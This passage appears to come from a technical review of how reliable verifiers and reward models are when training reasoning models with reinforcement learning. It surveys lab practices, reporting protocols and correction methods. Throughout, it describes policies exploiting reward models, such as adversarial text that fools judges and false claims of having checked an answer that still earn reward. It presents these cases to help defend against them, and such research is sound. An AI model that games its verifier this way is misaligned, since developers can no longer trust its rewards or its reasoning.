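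The table also suggests that the test should cover reasoning. For the same five verifiers, accuracy on answers alone gives an *R*² of only about 0.55 and 0.44. CompassVerifier accounts for much of the difference because it judged answers well but missed over 95% of the flawed positives.

A direct comparison supports this interpretation. When GPT-OSS-120B checked the reasoning as well as the answers, the two policies' average scores rose from 37.1 to 41.7 and from 43.2 to 47.1. However, the larger policy's score on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, fell from 41.3 to 31.6.

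Other studies with verified answers support the same conclusion but compare fewer verifiers or give less precise results. In the VerifyBench experiment, more accurate verifiers produced larger gains. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) found that its own verifiers trained better policies for AIME problems than the weaker Math-Verify did. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong language-model verifier mattered more when answers were harder to check.

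The test scores in that last study show how misleading a single figure can be. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the correct labels 94.05% of the time and Math-Verify only 5.95%. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the test included only answers on which the two disagreed. Math-Verify's score would then be a poor measure of how often it makes mistakes in ordinary training.

In *PRIME* and VerifyBench, the language-model verifiers also had the reference answer. The closest evidence for scoring without a reference answer comes from the PPO runs of Kim and colleagues, whose policies differed little in accuracy, and from RM-Bench, which compared only four reward models. Neither provides much evidence about proofs, where a developer has no known final answer to check against.

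## How do developers decide whether a reward model is fit to train on?

No known test score guarantees that a reward model is safe to train on, so developers have to weigh several measurements against the cost of a failed run. Some avoid the decision by training only on problems they can grade with a rule.

### What laboratories have published

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on mathematics, code and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the reward came from rules that checked the answer and its format. The developers had seen policies exploit both outcome and process reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining a reward model to keep up with these exploits would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the training.

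Gupta and Joshi think there is good reason to choose rules, because false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same *J*, and rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. However, the policy can then train only on problems whose answers a rule can parse.

Moonshot AI also restricted the problems it used to train its model Kimi k1.5. According to *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the developers removed multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, because a policy can too easily earn the reward on these without sound reasoning. They also removed any other general question that a model guessed correctly within eight tries without any working. To compare free-form answers with the reference answer, they trained a reward model.

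Testing each problem with eight guesses reliably removes only those whose answers are easiest to guess. If each guess has a 25% chance of being right, at least one of eight independent guesses will be right 90% of the time. If the chance is 5%, that falls to 34%, so about two-thirds of such problems stay in the training set. A policy with the same 5% chance per guess would still get at least one right answer in 96% of groups of 64 solutions.

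ByteDance, the company behind the model Seed1.5-Thinking, published a direct comparison of two verifiers. Both receive the reference answer and decide whether the policy's answer is equivalent to it. The first gives a verdict immediately, and the second reasons before deciding. The first sometimes changed its verdict on the same pair of answers, such as 2¹⁹ and 524288. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) reports these accuracies:

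| Verifier | Training examples | 456 cases labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | Over 98% | 82.7% |
| Reasons first | Over 99% | 99.3% |

The developers chose the 456 cases because the first verifier was unstable on them, so its score of 82.7% understates how well it does on ordinary answers. The second verifier made about three mistakes, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2% on cases like these. The comparison doesn't separate false positives from false negatives.

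*Seed1.5-Thinking* also states that reasoning makes the verifier harder to exploit, but accuracy on fixed cases doesn't measure resistance to exploitation. Huang and colleagues found that verifiers that wrote out their reasoning were easier to fool than one that didn't. The reasoning verifier in *Seed1.5-Thinking* also uses significant GPU computation, which its developers considered worthwhile.

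Rules can't grade a written proof, so DeepSeek later trained a language model to do it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that looks for problems in a proof, and a second step, called meta-verification, that checks whether those problems are real. The developers report that this step greatly reduced invented criticisms. Lai and colleagues found that judges can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and meta-verification addresses this weakness. But it can't reveal mistakes that the verifier never mentioned, which are the ones a policy can exploit.

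The developers alternated between improving the verifier and using it to train the model that writes the proofs. As the proofs became harder to judge, they used more computation for verification to label them automatically, then used those labels to improve the verifier. This keeps the verifier's training data close to the proofs the model currently writes, without new human labels. However, a wrong label that passes all the automatic checks would be treated as correct in the next round of training data.

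### A protocol for reporting verifier errors

These accounts are hard to compare because each laboratory measured something different. Gupta and Joshi found the same problem across the research literature and proposed a protocol. The table lists the protocol's main items.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its version and settings, and separately the grader used for the final evaluation |
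| Errors | False positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training |
| Stress tests | Results of deliberate attempts to fool a model-based verifier |
| Training | A trusted reward logged beside the training reward, and both the final and the best checkpoint |
| Evaluation | More than one model family, runs with random and format-only rewards, and benchmarks newer than the models |
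| Data | An audit of the reference answers |

Settings matter even for a simple rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. A policy trained with a rule-based checker could therefore have received quite different rewards depending on settings that a paper might not mention.

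Measuring the verifier's errors at the start and end of training shows whether the policy has moved towards outputs that the verifier misjudges. Almost all the error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected come from fixed sets of outputs. They suspect that such tests understate how often a policy produces exploitable false positives, but they found no study that had measured this directly during reinforcement learning. Nearly all the evidence also comes from one model family, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

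The trusted reward can be a score against an answer key for a subset of the problems. The developer logs this score, as in a pilot run, but doesn't train on it.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) shows why the control runs are useful. It trained policies for 100 steps with rewards from a language-model judge, from an answer key or at random. It then counted the MATH-500 problems that each trained policy could solve but the original model had failed in all four attempts, and those that the policy could no longer solve.

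| Reward | Problems gained | Problems lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 31 | 15 | 16 |
| Answer key | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Random | 25 | 22 | 3 |

The 31 newly solved problems are less impressive given that random rewards produced 25. Accuracy on the training problems distinguished the informative rewards from the random one after about 20 steps, so a short control run can show that a reward carries some information about correctness. The reward may still be unsafe, because policies often start exploiting a verifier much later.

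The protocol sets standards for publishing results but has no pass mark. Some of its measurements are available only after training, so a developer deciding whether to start has to rely on the initial error rates and the stress tests.

### A worked decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to train a policy on 10,000 mathematics problems that have no reference answers. The reward model will accept or reject each solution, and GRPO will use these verdicts as rewards. The developer also has 800 similar problems with reference answers and sets aside 200 of medium difficulty for later. The policy writes eight solutions to each of the other 600 problems, of which 200 are easy, 200 medium and 200 hard. The intervals come from resampling the problems.

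| Problems | Solutions that are correct | TPR | FPR | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.72 ± 0.07 |
| Medium | 40% | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.60 ± 0.07 |
| Hard | 8% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 ± 0.12 |
| All | 43% | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

The overall figure looks usable, but the reward model may not favour correct solutions at all on the hard problems. The developer then samples a larger pool of solutions and uses the reward model's underlying scores for best-of-N selection.

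| Solutions to choose from | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 4 | 89% | 57% | 10% |
| 16 | 92% | 65% | 9% |
| 64 | 92% | 58% | 5% |

On medium problems, accuracy is lower at 64 samples than at 16, which suggests that a few wrong solutions get very high scores. The developer reads the 50 highest-scoring wrong solutions and finds that 31 contain a claim that the answer was checked but show no check. As a stress test, the developer adds such a claim to 300 wrong solutions that the reward model had rejected. The reward model accepts 84 of them, or 28%. It accepts none of 300 empty or content-free responses.

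Training on all the problems would be a poor choice because the policy could learn to write the false claim on any of them, and the rewards on hard problems would be close to random. Training on only the easy problems would be safer, but the policy already solves most of them and could still be rewarded for writing the false claim.

The developer therefore repairs the reward model by training it further on the policy's own solutions, including wrong ones with the false claim. A retest on the 200 medium problems kept aside gives these results:

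| Test on medium problems | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| *J* | 0.60 ± 0.07 | 0.66 ± 0.07 |
| Accuracy with best-of-64 | 58% | 67% |
| Wrong solutions accepted once they include the false claim | 28% | 3% |

The change in *J* could be due to chance. The other two tests give better evidence that the repair worked, because the false claim was rare in ordinary samples and so had little effect on *J*. The developer now trains on the easy and medium problems and leaves out the hard ones. Every 50 steps, they compare the reward with accuracy on problems that have reference answers, and stop if the reward keeps rising while accuracy doesn't.

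The requirement that *J* be above zero has the best support of the limits in this example, from Rad and colleagues' theory and experiments on random errors. But it is only a minimum, as Egashira and colleagues showed with the "python" error, and no experiment shows that a *J* of 0.60 is enough.

Good evidence also shows that a falling best-of-N curve is a sign of overrated solutions, but stopping at 64 depends on judgement and budget, since the fall can come later, as it did for Cobbe and colleagues. Refusing to train because of the 28% is also a cautious judgement, because a policy may never find such a weakness, as in one of Huang and colleagues' runs. The 50-step interval and the boundaries between easy, medium and hard are conventions that a developer could reasonably change.

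### Supplying answers or retraining the reward model

A reward model that can't judge hard problems may do better with reference answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, researchers had the language model Qwen3-32B judge solutions written by the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Reference answers raised the judge's accuracy by 16 percentage points. After further training as a judge, Qwen3-32B reached 92% accuracy with reference answers, about 10 points higher than without them.

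The policies did not benefit from reference answers in the same way. Before training, the policy averaged 35.2% on five mathematics competitions. Training against the prompted judge raised this to 41.2% with reference answers and 41.9% without them. Training against the specially trained judges raised it to 43.2% with answers and 43.4% without. One possible reason is that the small policy did not learn to exploit the extra errors of the judge without answers, though a stronger policy or one trained for longer might. Writing reference answers for thousands of hard problems is expensive, so this result is a reason to test whether they help before paying for all of them.

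The same researchers tested whether to train the judge on the policy's own solutions. They sampled 16 solutions per problem from the policy, had the larger model GPT-OSS-120B label them, and kept a balanced set of 18,774 examples. They rewarded the judge when its verdict matched the label. For comparison, they trained two other judges on solutions from different models. None of the judges in the table received reference answers when scoring the policy.

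| Judge used as the reward model | Policy's average on five competitions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompted only | 41.9% |
| Trained on solutions from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1% |
| Trained on solutions from the stronger Qwen3-8B | 40.4% |
| Trained on the policy's own solutions | 43.4% |

Each of the three trained judges became more accurate on new solutions from the model whose solutions it had learned from, but only the one trained on the policy's solutions produced a better policy than prompting did. Its advantage over prompting was small and uneven, from a gain of 6.6 points on one competition to a loss of 3.5 on another. This judge learned only from solutions the policy wrote before reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit would last as the policy changes.

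Retraining also can't give a judge an ability it lacks. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own solutions, training it as a judge barely changed its accuracy, and the resulting policy averaged 37.8%, compared with 38.8% when the judge was only prompted. Training the 32-billion-parameter judges took 128 graphics processors, which is expensive for a developer who has to repeat it.

These experiments dealt with a judge's ordinary mistakes, but Gupta and Joshi describe a study of exploitable ones. It searched for short pieces of text that made a judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during GRPO fell from 655 to 42. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. However, a new search found other text that made the retrained judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers.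 Passing a retest on known text is therefore weak evidence that no other text will fool the judge.

Another approach is to give the policy fewer chances to exploit the reward model. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, using a process reward model as the only reward lowered a policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.11% to 31.16%. The study avoided the problem by using the process reward model only when every solution in a group had failed. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each covered only one task or a few models.

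### Combining a rule with a model

If a rule rejects too many correct answers, a developer can have a model recheck the rejected answers. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. An answer counted as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual check of 200 such answers found one mistake. Most of the rule's errors came from differences in language, formatting or notation.

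These errors removed much of the training signal. Early in training, the rule marked every solution wrong for about half of the problems, compared with 35% for the language models. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to recheck the rejected answers against the reference. This added about 6% to the compute used in training. The table compares policies trained with the rule alone and with TinyV added.

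| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% → 68.7% | 62.7% → 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% → 73.4% | 79.8% → 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% → 43.4% | 48.2% → 53.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% → 32.4% | 38.0% → 37.0% |

Most of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check with rules. They also trained on problems where the rule was known to make mistakes. A developer whose problems have plain numerical answers would probably see a smaller gain.

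Rechecking rejections can only add acceptances, so it raises both the TPR and the FPR or leaves them unchanged. If the model accepts a share *a* of the correct answers that the rule rejected and a share *b* of the incorrect ones, the change in *J* is

$$(1-\text{TPR})\,a - (1-\text{FPR})\,b$$

where the TPR and FPR are those of the rule. Suppose the rule has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of zero, and the model has an *a* of 0.90 and a *b* of 0.05. The combination has a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.05, so *J* rises from 0.80 to 0.93. If the rule's TPR were already 0.98, the same model would lower *J* from 0.98 to about 0.95.

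Even when *J* rises, adding a model to the rule gives the policy a verifier that it could learn to exploit. Xu and colleagues tested TinyV against a rule's naturally occurring false negatives, but Gupta and Joshi note that they did not report TinyV's own false positive rate. The fine-tuned verifier that failed in Huang and colleagues' experiments also judged only answers that a rule had rejected.

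### Correcting for measured error rates

A developer who can't improve the verifier can try to correct the rewards mathematically. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each reward *r* of 1 or 0 with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions (a TPR of 0.9) and 30% of incorrect ones (an FPR of 0.3), an accepted solution gets a reward of about 1.17 and a rejected one gets −0.5. Correct solutions then average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and incorrect ones average 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

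Ordinary GRPO would cancel this correction when it normalises the rewards within each group. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore mostly used Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They measured each reward model's error rates on labelled examples, half of which were correct answers they had corrupted. The table shows accuracy with and without the correction.

| Reward model and task | Measured *J* | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
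|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, GSM8K | 0.46 | 64.0% → 68.5% | 72.6% → 74.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, GSM8K | 0.59 | 52.5% → 59.2% | 70.9% → 73.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, code | 0.24 | 8.6% → 8.7% | 9.0% → 10.5% |

The correction helped in every case, but probably not by identifying wrong rewards. When one pair of error rates covers every problem, the formula multiplies all of the variant's advantages by 1/*J*. The same solutions gain and lose probability as before, and the reward only becomes stronger relative to the drift penalty. A developer might get part of the benefit by weakening that penalty. In one test with artificial errors, the corrected policy reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for training with perfect rewards, which also suggests that the correction does more than remove errors.

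The measured rates may also be wrong for the policy's own solutions. This could explain why, without the correction, training with AceMath-7B-RM produced worse policies than training with Llama3.1-8B-ORM, even though AceMath-7B-RM had a higher *J*. Measuring the rates took about 1,500 labelled examples, and even then the estimate of *J* could be off by 0.11, according to El Mansouri and colleagues' own bound.

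Gupta and Joshi describe a related method by Cai and colleagues that needs only the false negative rate. It updates its estimate of that rate during training by sending about 10% of the answers a rule rejects to a small verifier. With artificial errors that depended on the answer's format, the method scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, corrections improved scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule.

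Researchers have tested these corrections against random errors, format-related rejections and the natural errors of a few reward models, but not against false positives that a policy can exploit. Cai and colleagues' method failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels, where only rechecking the labels helped.

Developers may not need to check everything if a few problems cause most of the false rewards. In Zhang's study of weak unit tests, repairing the tests for the worst 18 of 250 tasks would remove about half of the false rewards.
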